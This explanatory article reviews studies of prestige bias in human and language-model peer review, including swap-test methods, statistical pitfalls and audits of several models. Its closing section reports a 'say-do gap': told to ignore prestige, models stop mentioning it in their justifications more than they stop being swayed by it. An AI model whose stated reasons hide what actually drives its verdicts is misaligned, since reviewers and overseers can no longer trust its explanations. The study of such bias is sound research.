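# Prestige bias in language models' judgements, and whether models admit it

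## What is prestige bias, and how is it measured?

Prestige bias is a shift in how a work is judged, caused by the standing of its author, institution or venue rather than by any change in the work. Researchers have studied it mostly in peer review, where experts advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper. Language models now do some of this judging, and researchers have begun to test them for the same bias.

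The clearest human case of prestige bias comes from *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), which varied the author's name shown to reviewers of a finance paper. Vernon Smith, the 2002 Nobel laureate in economics, wrote the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate at the same institute of Chapman University. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, whose editor invited some 3,300 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

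| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Compared with showing no name, showing Inoua's name raised the rejection rate by about 17 percentage points, and showing Smith's lowered it by about 26. Reviewers also gave higher marks under Smith's name on all six routine questions about the paper, such as whether the data supported its conclusions and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues liken this to the halo effect, in which a rater extends a good impression of a person to qualities the rater has yet to assess.

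The invitations to these three groups did not name the author, because a name also affects who agrees to review. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted knowing that Inoua was the author were milder than those who learned it from the manuscript. With this self-selection, Inoua's disadvantage relative to full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage was significant.

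This study used only one manuscript, with an extreme contrast of names, and the reviewers knew they were part of a study, though not what it was testing. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, leave open whether such a large effect will recur in real editorial decisions, where more is at stake. However, the editor did use the reviewers' reports to make a real decision on the manuscript.

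"Bias" here means only a measured shift in a model's judgement. The shift may or may not be a mistake, since an author's record may be evidence of a paper's quality.

### What the wider human evidence shows

Merton named the pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), long before anyone ran such an experiment. Drawing largely on interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that eminent scientists get disproportionately great credit for their contributions, while unknown scientists get disproportionately little for comparable ones. The name comes from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. The Matthew effect is broader than prestige bias, since most of Merton's cases concern credit after publication, such as which author of a joint paper readers remember. In one anecdote that comes very close to an experiment, a committee of the British Association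 for the Advancement of Science turned down a manuscript that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name, taking it for the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton admitted that "next to nothing is known" about how often editors and referees behave this way.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) measured prestige bias at a computer science conference. They randomly assigned half the reviewers to single-blind review, in which reviewers could see the authors' names and institutions, and half to double-blind review, in which they could not. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews of each kind. They then estimated how much a famous author or a leading institution raised the odds of a favourable single-blind review, after adjusting for a quality score based on the double-blind reviews.

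A famous author (one with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the same conference) multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63. A top-50 university multiplied them by 1.58, and one of four large technology companies by 2.10. For a paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review, a multiplier of 1.63 raises the chance to about 35%, and 2.10 raises it to about 41%. On a roughly similar scale, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2, compared with no name.

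The conference estimate has a weakness that explains much about how later experimenters designed their tests. Each paper kept its real authors, and papers from top universities may be better on average. The analysis adjusted for quality using scores from two double-blind reviewers per paper, but those scores correlated at only 0.38. Such noisy scores miss part of a paper's true quality, and the analysis can mistake the effect of that missing part for an effect of the university. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, simulated conferences with no bias and found that the test could report bias half the time or more, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%.

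Stelmakh and colleagues raised a second problem, with how reviewers were matched to papers. Reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who saw authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and leaned towards papers from top institutions, so the two pairs of reviewers for each paper were not quite alike. Stelmakh and colleagues say they neither prove nor disprove the original finding, but the finding is weaker evidence than the finance experiment, where every reviewer judged the same text.

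Other studies suggest that the size of the effect varies a good deal with the setting. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, compared the same two systems and found that single-blind reviews favoured more senior coauthors. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, though part of that disagreement was noise. Another study gives its result in its title, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*. Comparisons between a model and human reviewers should therefore use a range of effect sizes, with the Nobel laureate result near the top.

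### When the judge is a language model

An LLM judge is a language model used to score a text or to choose the better of several. The set-up can be simple. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a finance paper and a three-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, a recommendation, four scores from 0 to 10 and an overall score from 0 to 100. Reviewers already use such tools, whether or not the venue allows it. Lu and colleagues cite a detector's estimate that about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI.

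A language model's behaviour comes from two broad phases of training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That text includes a great deal about people and institutions, so the model also learns associations between names and reputations. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, using example answers and feedback on its own answers. This phase shapes how the model follows instructions, which requests it declines and how it words a verdict.

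### The swap test

Experimenters use a swap test to find out whether a label sways such a judge. They present the same text under different labels and compare the verdicts. The method comes from studies of hiring. In a job-application audit, researchers write fictitious résumés, put names on them at random, send them to employers and count the replies each group of names receives. Because the names are assigned at random, a name can't be a proxy for the quality of the résumé, which removes the main problem with the conference estimate.

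This method is harder to use with human judges, because an employer who receives one résumé twice under two names will notice. Researchers have to write many different résumés and hope that differences in quality average out. Peer review has the same difficulty. Tomkins and colleagues recount a study by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers caught three of the papers, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. However, the study had no parallel group judging the papers under their original names, and reviewers agree so poorly with one another that they might have rejected many of the papers anyway.

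A language model doesn't remember earlier requests unless someone supplies them. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Prestige over merit*, their audit of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which let them submit one manuscript thousands of times and change only the author line.

1. Choose the texts and strip out whatever identifies the real authors. This takes more than deleting names. GPT-4o-mini correctly named the authors of six of the ten papers in the audit, with no internet access, and Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could.
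2. Write labels that differ in standing and in as little else as possible. The audit paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, some 30 miles away, and Stanford with a less known public university in California, to keep geography roughly constant.
3. Insert each label into an otherwise identical prompt, and prepare one version with no label. As in the finance experiment, the unlabelled version shows whether a famous name helps, an obscure one hurts, or both.
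4. Send every version as a separate request, so that no earlier version is in the model's view.
5. Compare the verdicts text by text. With numerical scores, the result is an average difference. With verdicts such as accept or reject, it is a count of flips, meaning verdicts that change when only the label changes.

This procedure works for any social cue, not just authorship. A social cue is any label about who made, published or endorsed a text, as opposed to what the text says.

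The number of responses in such experiments can be misleading. Howell and colleagues combined 40 names, 4 universities and 10 papers and ran each combination 50 times, which gives 80,000 labelled responses to each of their five prompts. These measure the model's behaviour on those ten papers very precisely, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would judge other papers, because all the responses are about the same ten.

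### Telling a flip from noise

A model usually writes its answer by drawing each word at random from a set of likely candidates. The same prompt can therefore produce "accept" on one run and "reject" on the next, even when the label hasn't changed. Lu and colleagues found this variation in their referee, so they ran every paper four times and averaged the scores.

In a swap test, random variation between runs creates false flips, where the verdict changes even though the name had no effect. If a model accepts an essay with probability *p* regardless of the name on it, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 18% for an essay the model accepts 90% of the time, and 50% for a borderline essay it accepts half the time. A report that the verdict flipped in 30% of cases is therefore hard to interpret without the repeat-run baseline, which is how often the verdict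 changes when the identical prompt runs twice. Making the model always choose the most likely word removes most of the variation, but it also hides how close the decision was.

The baseline shows how much of the flipping is ordinary noise, but it can miss a real effect, so the direction of the flips matters too. Suppose the model accepts an essay 60% of the time under a famous name and 50% of the time under an unknown one. In a pair of runs, one under each name, the model accepts the essay only under the famous name with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and only under the unknown name with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The decisions differ in 50% of pairs, the same rate as when both runs use the unknown name. The flip rate alone therefore doesn't reveal the effect, but the difference between the two directions, 0.30 − 0.20, equals the ten-point shift in acceptance.

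An invented example shows how to test for this bias. A model judges 40 essays as pass or fail, once under a famous name and once under an unknown one. Its verdict changes on 12 of them, with 10 passing only under the famous name and 2 only under the unknown one. The pass rate is therefore (10 − 2)/40, or 20 percentage points, higher under the famous name, although the verdict changed on 30% of the essays.

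Could chance produce a split of 10 to 2? The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, sets aside the 28 essays on which the verdicts agree, since they favour neither name. If the name made no difference, each of the 12 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Twelve tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences. The number of sequences with at least 10 heads is:

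- exactly 10 heads: 66
- exactly 11 heads: 12
- exactly 12 heads: 1

That makes 79 sequences, and 79/4,096 is about 0.019. The test doubles this figure to *p* ≈ 0.039, because an equally large preference for the unknown name would have been just as surprising. If names had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about one in 26 experiments.

By the usual threshold of 0.05, a split of 10 to 2 is evidence of a shift, but weak evidence. If one of the ten flips had gone the other way, the split would have been 9 to 3 and *p* about 0.15. With a split of 7 to 5, *p* would be about 0.77, and the 12 flips would give no reason to think the name had an effect. The coin-toss test also assumes that the 40 pairs come from 40 separate essays. If an experimenter ran 4 essays ten times each and entered the results as 40 pairs, a single essay on which the name had a strong effect could produce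 most of the flips, and the test would overstate the evidence.

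## Do models score the same research paper higher when the author is eminent?

Usually they do. Four teams have run swap tests on language models acting as peer reviewers, and in each test at least some of the models scored a paper higher under an eminent name or institution than under an obscure one. The shifts vary a good deal between models, and most look small compared with the effect of a Nobel laureate's name on human reviewers. A fifth study kept the real authors' names and found that the models' scores contain information that the authors' standing does not explain.

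### Famous economists and famous universities

Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 330 recent economics articles, three from each of 110 journals, and made 27 versions of each, for a total of 8,910. Ten versions of each article carried the name of a top-ranked economist (five men and five women), ten carried a randomly generated name with no academic position, six carried an institution, and one carried no name or institution. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each rated every version once. The researchers asked the models for a recommendation to a top-five economics journal, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

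The table gives the average change in rating compared with the version that showed no author or institution. Changes of 0.09 or more are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Label on the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Top female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
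| Random female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

A top male economist's name added 0.39 points to GPT-4o mini's rating of a paper. This was more than the effect of a large difference in journal standing: the model rated papers from the top 25 journals only 0.30 points higher than papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th.

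Famous names barely changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratings compared with no name, but random names lowered them slightly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that random names made no significant difference, but their regression shows small, statistically significant effects for Claude and GPT-4o mini. A random name is arguably the better baseline, because it separates the effect of fame from the effect of adding any name. Compared with a random name, a top male economist's name raised ratings by 0.31 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.39 for Gemma, 0.20 for Llama and 0.08 for Claude. The increase for Claude is small enough that it could be chance.

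The random names belonged to nobody in economics, so this experiment compares prominent economists with apparent outsiders and doesn't show how an ordinary economist would fare. An earlier version of the study included lesser-known economists, and the models rated prominent ones significantly higher.

Llama's result may understate its bias, because its average rating in the study's main sample was 5.72 out of 6, which leaves little room for a famous name to raise the score. The lower ratings for top women than for top men are also hard to interpret, because the two groups may not be equally famous. GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama showed no such gap with random names.

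### Small shifts near an acceptance threshold

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Howell and colleagues collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about their ten papers, all from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In two prompts, the model acted as an editor, giving a quality score from 1 to 100 and deciding whether to reject the paper without review. In three more, it acted as a specialist reviewer, giving a quality score, writing comments and making a recommendation.

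Replacing Harvard or Stanford with a low-prestige university lowered the editor's score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, an increase that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). The editor's rejection rate hardly changed.

The study also split the results by field, gender and race, which meant running many tests. With 65 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 96% even if no effect exists. Howell and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test to keep that overall chance at 5%. The prestige penalty in editor scores remained significant after the correction in all three fields: 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. Prestige had no significant effect on rejections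 in any single field, even before the correction.

One result about rejections did remain significant after correction. Howell and colleagues compared the gap between women and men at the two low-prestige universities with the gap at Harvard and Stanford. The rejection gap was 1.6 percentage points worse for women at the low-prestige universities, and the gap in reviewer scores was 0.6% worse. The evidence for this difference between the two gaps is stronger than the evidence for either gap alone. Neither gap was significant after correction, and the estimates at Harvard and Stanford leaned in women's favour.

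The study's most prominent figure is less certain. Showing an author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with showing none, about a quarter of the average rate. But the version with no author ran only 500 times and produced 41 rejections (8.2%). Chance alone would typically move such a count by about six, or 1.2 percentage points. Howell and colleagues report a much smaller standard error of 0.35 points, probably because their method groups responses by author name, which puts all 500 anonymous responses into a single group.

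How much a 1% change in score matters depends on how tightly the scores cluster. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's overall scores for 276 finance papers averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. One percent of that average is 0.82 points, about a third of the standard deviation.

Suppose an editor advances the top 30% of papers, and the scores follow a bell curve. The cutoff is then about 83.2. A paper that would have scored 90 still passes easily after losing 1%, but one that would have scored 83.5 drops to 82.7 and fails. If every paper in a group loses 0.82 points and the cutoff stays the same, only 19% of the group passes instead of 30%. The numbers come from two models and two sets of papers, so this example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't estimate a real penalty.

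The choice of papers helps to explain why affiliation barely changed the rejection rate in the audit. All ten articles had already passed review at a leading journal, and most were far from the borderline between acceptance and rejection, so an affiliation couldn't change many decisions. As editor, the model never rejected a paper from the physical or social sciences. Its overall rejection rate was almost exactly 10%, which is what would happen if it rejected one biology paper nearly every time and the other nine papers almost never. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for weaker, unpublished submissions, but they didn't test any.

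### When a whole-number rating hides the shift

The same clustering can hide a bias completely. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference, half accepted and half rejected. They chose eight universities with high public rankings and eight with low ones, and paired each university with a male and a female name. Each paper therefore had 16 versions with a high-ranked university and 16 with a low-ranked one, which gives 256 comparisons per paper.

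They recorded two kinds of rating. A hard rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model writes when it always chooses the most likely next word. A soft rating uses the probabilities behind that choice. The experimenters keep the review comments the model has just written, read off the probability *P*(*r*) that it assigns to each possible rating *r*, and take the weighted average:

soft rating = 1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + … + 10 × *P*(10)

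An invented example shows how a university's name can change the soft rating but not the hard one. For a paper from an obscure university, a model assigns probabilities of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25 to ratings of 5, 6 and 7. The hard rating is 6 and the soft rating is 6.10. For the same paper from a famous university, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The hard rating is still 6, because 6 is still the most likely rating, but the soft rating rises to 6.20.

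The table shows how often each group of universities received the higher rating on accepted papers, for five of the nine models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report soft ratings for seven models, but not for Gemini or GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Hard: strong higher / weak higher / tied | Soft: strong higher / weak higher / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 68.6% / 26.6% / 4.8% |
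| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% / 97.2% | 56.8% / 27.7% / 15.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% / 67.5% | 49.8% / 29.6% / 20.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% / 6.2% / 78.5% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% / 67.4% | not reported |

All nine models favoured the strong universities on both accepted and rejected papers, and so did every available set of soft ratings. These percentages show the direction of the shift but not its size, because an advantage of 0.01 points counts as much as an advantage of two points.

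Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that post-training may mask a model's preference without removing it, but rounding is a simpler explanation for the figures. Rounding ratings to whole numbers would hide a small shift in any model, whatever its post-training. Ministral 8B's soft ratings broke most of the ties in its hard ratings, but they didn't favour the strong university more often. Excluding ties, the soft ratings favoured it in 72% of comparisons and the hard ratings in 74%. To show that post-training hides the preference, experimenters would need to test the same model before and after it.

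The hidden shift can still affect decisions. In the invented example, a model that samples its rating would give a 7 on 30% of runs under the famous university and on 25% under the obscure one. If a journal averaged several runs, or ranked papers by soft rating, its results would therefore reflect a difference that doesn't show in a single hard rating.

Credentials sometimes had more effect than universities. GPT-4o mini gave the higher hard rating to the version from the strong university in about 15% of comparisons on accepted papers. When the author line listed either 100 publications at top venues or none, it rated the version listing 100 higher in over 40%. Most models also favoured a senior principal investigator over an undergraduate. Some models favoured male names and others female names.

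In the preprint of *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) also turned four models' ratings into accept-or-reject decisions. They set a cutoff from the ratings of papers with no author information, then counted how many decisions changed when an affiliation was added. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 17.5% of accepted papers became rejections when the affiliation was a weak university, and 10.3% did when it was a strong one. Prestige can hardly explain the rejections under a strong university, so adding any author line seems to change some decisions. The difference between the two figures, about 7 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of prestige's effect. Across the four models, counting changes in both directions, this difference ranged from about 2 to 7 points.

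It is unclear where the cutoff falls. ICLR accepted 31.7% of submissions, and the preprint describes the cutoff as the 31.7th percentile of ratings. Read literally, that cutoff would accept about two-thirds of the papers.

### Unfamiliar CVs and well-known names

A model can get information about an author's standing from the prompt, which may describe the author's achievements, or from its training data. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested these two sources separately in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, using Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Mixtral 8×7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model scored abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology from 1 to 5 on each of ten criteria.

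For the first route, they had a language model invent an impressive CV and an unimpressive one for the first author of each of 500 abstracts. The baseline prompt gave the author's real name and no CV. For the second route, they listed 20 famous researchers in each field and attached their names, without CVs, to 1,000 other abstracts. The baseline prompt for this route gave no author.

Unimpressive CVs lowered scores, and this was the most consistent effect. Famous names raised scores less consistently, and impressive CVs had the least effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores did not change significantly overall with an impressive CV, but they rose consistently with a famous name. The prompt included only the famous researchers' names, so any effect of their fame must have come from associations the model learned in training.

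The two routes still overlap, because the invented CVs often named real universities. Even when a CV was new to the model, its most prestigious line could be familiar.

A larger problem is how Sajeva and Merialdo chose which abstracts to analyse. Many abstracts already had the top score of 5, which a famous name can't raise, so in their detailed analysis they looked for increases only among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases only among the highest-scoring tenth. But some abstracts land in the lowest tenth partly because the exact wording of the prompt happened to produce a low score. Almost any change to the prompt would tend to raise those scores and lower scores in the top tenth. These changes could look like prestige bias even if the models ignored prestige.

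The researchers ran the tests twice and got identical results, which rules out random variation between runs but not sensitivity to wording. The study also lacked the right controls, an unknown name and an unremarkable CV.

### How much of the score does author standing explain?

Lu and colleagues instead tested whether a model's score reflects anything about a paper beyond who wrote it. They gave GPT-4o finance papers from 2024 conferences with the authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgements visible, then checked which papers the three leading finance journals published within two years.

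A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals, an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. This estimate adjusts for three measures of standing: whether an author worked at a top-twenty finance school, the authors' record in the same three journals, and whether any of them had served as an editor. The score still predicted publication after this adjustment, which suggests that it reflected more than these three measures. It predicted about equally well for established authors, editors and early-career teams, with no significant differences between them.

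The model's scores for correctness and clarity were predictive, but its scores for originality and significance were not. GPT-5's scores showed the same split between correctness and contribution, although its overall score was a weaker predictor (significant only at the 10% level).

This is evidence that model reviewers judge a paper by more than who wrote it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues similarly found that, with the names removed, all four of their models gave higher ratings, on average, to papers from higher-ranked journals.

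However, neither result rules out prestige bias. Suppose GPT-4o added two points to every paper from a top-twenty school. The regression already adjusts for the school, so it would account for those two points, and the rest of the score could predict publication as well as before. Only a swap test would reveal the bonus, and Lu and colleagues didn't change any names. They also found that author standing didn't predict publication in their sample, and they take this to mean that reputation explains little of the score's power to predict publication. But GPT-4o could still give a bonus for reputation even if reputation didn't predict publication.

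The sample also limits what the test can detect. In 82% of the papers, at least one author had already published in a top-three journal, so there were few real outsiders to compare. Only 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals within the two years, which makes every estimate imprecise.

### Are models more biased than human reviewers?

The effect of a university's name seems smaller for models than for people, though the comparison is rough. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, a high-prestige affiliation multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 1.08. At the computer science conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied, a top-50 university multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.58 (nearly 10 percentage points for a paper that otherwise had a 25% chance), though that estimate has the weaknesses described earlier. The simulated decisions in *Justice in Judgment* moved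 by 2 to 7 percentage points. In the finance experiment, Vernon Smith's name cut the rejection rate by 26 percentage points compared with no name.

These figures don't show that models are fairer than human reviewers, partly because the papers differed. Smith's manuscript was an unpublished working paper that reviewers might reasonably have rejected, whereas the economics articles and the ten in the audit had already passed peer review. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think this may partly explain the larger human effect, and they say the effect sizes can't be compared directly.

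The labels also differ, because a Nobel laureate versus an early-career colleague is a more extreme contrast than Harvard versus a public university in the same state. The closest match among the model studies is the set of top economists, but the outcome there was a rating from 1 to 6. We can't convert an increase of 0.39 on that scale into a rejection rate without knowing how many papers were near the line between two recommendations.

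The effect of a famous name also depends on how widely scores vary. Human reviewers often disagree widely, so a small increase in score can make little difference to how papers rank. GPT-4o's scores for finance papers fell within a narrow range, where the same increase would reorder many more papers. A fair comparison would express each effect relative to the spread of that judge's scores and check how many final decisions it changed.

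A strict comparison of people and models would have both judge the same unpublished manuscripts, with the same labels and on the same form. None of these studies did this. Howell and colleagues call such a comparison the natural next step, but it would require many human reviewers, because each version of a manuscript needs its own group.

The four swap tests also used older models, from early 2025 or before. The newest model in any of the five studies is GPT-5, released in August 2025, and it appears only in the study that never swapped names. Model size may also matter. Sajeva and Merialdo found that their smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected by author information. In *Justice in Judgment*, the soft ratings of Llama 3.1 70B favoured strong universities in 67% of comparisons that weren't ties, against 60% for the 8B version, but the larger model's hard ratings were tied more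 often. Two comparisons within one family of models are not enough to predict how the much more capable models of 2026 would behave.

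## Which other social cues change a model's verdict?

In swap tests, models have changed their verdicts in response to venues, citation counts, professional titles, majority opinion, nationality and labels attributing the text to an AI. Some of these cues seem to have much more effect than a university's name, but the headline figures often include random variation between runs, and some cues affect verdicts for reasons other than prestige.

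### Picking one paper out of ten

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether prestige affects which paper a model recommends. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics and paired each question with ten real papers. The prompt listed each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The model had to recommend one paper and justify the choice in two or three sentences.

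Each set of ten contained three top-tier papers, three mid-tier papers, two low-tier papers and two recent ones, with tiers based on citations. The researchers then altered the labels in two ways:

- **Swap.** High-tier and low-tier papers exchanged labels. In one set, a paper from a leading language-technology conference, with 767 citations, traded places with a paper from an obscure venue, with 60.
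- **Inflation.** Mid-tier papers received elite venues and affiliations, author h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times as many citations.

The titles, abstracts and order of the papers stayed the same. Five of the eight models were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other three were leading or near-leading commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all run without extended reasoning.

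The swap changed 39.2% of recommendations overall, and inflation changed 21.7%.

| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after inflation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 |
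| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 |

These rates combine three wordings of the prompt, two of which told the model to ignore prestige. With the neutral wording alone, the swap changed 44.2% of recommendations.

### How much of this is noise?

Jinadu and colleagues ran every model at its default settings, which usually involve random sampling, and they don't report how often repeated identical runs disagree. This random variation could be large. If a model picks the same one of two papers 88% of the time, two identical runs will disagree 21% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.4's rate after the swap.

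The inflation column is a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Both columns compare one run under the real labels with one run under altered labels, so they should contain about the same amount of noise. Unless inflation somehow made the model's choices steadier, noise can't account for much more than the inflation column shows. For GPT-5.4, that leaves about 10 of the 22 points as an effect of the swap. The gap is 10 to 13 points for all three commercial models, and it is safer to treat that gap as the swap's minimum effect than to treat the headline rates as estimates of the effect.

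The best evidence of a real effect is that top-tier papers received a smaller share of the recommendations after the label swap. They made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their real labels, but only 32.5% after the swap, which is close to what random picking would give them. Noise can't explain this fall, because rerunning the original prompts would leave the share at about 52%. But Jinadu and colleagues report this result only for all eight models together, so the small models may account for much of it.

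Another of their results seems to suggest the opposite. After the swap, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher authority score (a weighted sum of the cues on its label), whereas most should have if models simply followed prestige. But top-tier papers lost 19.6 points of all recommendations while 39.2% of recommendations changed, so at least half of the changes must have been from a top-tier paper to one outside that tier. Many of the abandoned papers had just received low-tier labels, so their replacements should usually have had higher scores.

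The two results could be consistent if some top-tier papers kept their labels, or if the researchers scored each abandoned paper by its old label. Their description doesn't make clear whether either happened, so the 40.9% is weak evidence for or against an attraction to prestige.

The inflation results are also hard to interpret. When inflation changed a recommendation, the new choice had a higher authority score 68.2% of the time. But the inflated papers received only 27.1% of all recommendations, compared with the 25.6% expected by chance, and all three commercial models picked them slightly less often than chance.

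A swap test should compare how often a model picks a paper before and after inflation, rather than comparing its picks with chance. Before inflation, mid-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates but got 20.8% of the recommendations, so a model could pick them more often afterwards and still fall short of chance. The share for the whole mid-tier rose by only 2 points, which suggests a small effect.

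Even that estimate is doubtful, because the study's numbers conflict. The study describes one inflated paper per set, which would make the chance rate 10%. It also states that every inflated paper was mid-tier, yet it reports that inflated papers received 27.1% of recommendations and the whole mid-tier only 22.8%.

### Which part of the label mattered most?

To weigh the cues against one another, Jinadu and colleagues first ran a pilot in which all ten candidates had the same title and abstract and only the labels differed. They then estimated how strongly each cue predicted the model's choice and scaled the weights to add up to 1:

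| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.353 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.292 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.187 |
| Citation count | 0.137 |
| Affiliation | 0.031 |

Affiliation had almost no weight, although other experimenters found that a university's name can shift a review score. The name may matter mainly when a model has no better indication of standing. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, the author line gave the model little else to judge standing by, whereas here the model also saw the venue, the citations and the authors' h-indices.

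These weights come from three small models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so their order may differ for the commercial models. The cues also predicted the choices poorly. The pilot scored 0.033 on a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over ignoring the labels. Although the papers differed only in their labels, something else, such as a paper's place in the list, must have decided most of the choices.

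### The say-do gap

Two of the three prompts told the models to disregard prestige. The mild instruction asked them to judge only technical contribution, method and relevance, and to ignore fame, institutional prestige, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one added venue to what they should ignore and told them to judge by the abstract alone. Jinadu and colleagues measured how often the labels changed the recommendation and how often the model's justification used words about authority.

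| Instruction | Justifications mentioning authority | Recommendations changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

Under the strong instruction, mentions of prestige fell by 24.0 percentage points, but verdict flips fell by only 12.9. Jinadu and colleagues call this difference the say-do gap. They conclude that anyone who checks for bias by reading the justifications will underestimate it, because an instruction reduces mentions of prestige more than it reduces the influence of prestige on the verdict.

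That may be true, but the experiment exaggerates the gap because both instructions also told the model what to write. The mild one asked for a justification "focusing only on technical merit", and the strong one asked for one based exclusively on the research in the abstract. A model that obeyed would stop mentioning citations whether or not they still affected its choice. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to tell the model to ignore prestige when choosing, without telling it what to put in the justification.

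Noise also distorts the comparison, because an instruction can reduce mentions to zero but can't stop a model from changing its answer at random. If 20% of recommendations would change between identical runs, the flips above that floor would fall from about 24% to 11%. That is a drop of roughly half, compared with 29% in the raw figures. Mentions fell by 76%, so the gap would shrink but not disappear.

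The count of mentions is also imprecise, because it comes from a program that searched the justifications for certain words. Of its hits, 28% concerned "impact" and 14% concerned how recent a paper was. A model can call a method impactful because of what the abstract reports, so a hit on "impact" may not refer to a social cue.

The mild instruction reduced flips in four of the five small models but raised them by 2.4 to 4.8 points in the three commercial ones. The increase is statistically significant only when the three are combined (*p* = 0.02). The mild instruction may have had a weak effect overall partly because it left out venue, the cue with the largest weight in the pilot. The strong instruction was both more emphatic and more complete, so the experiment can't show which of these made it work better.

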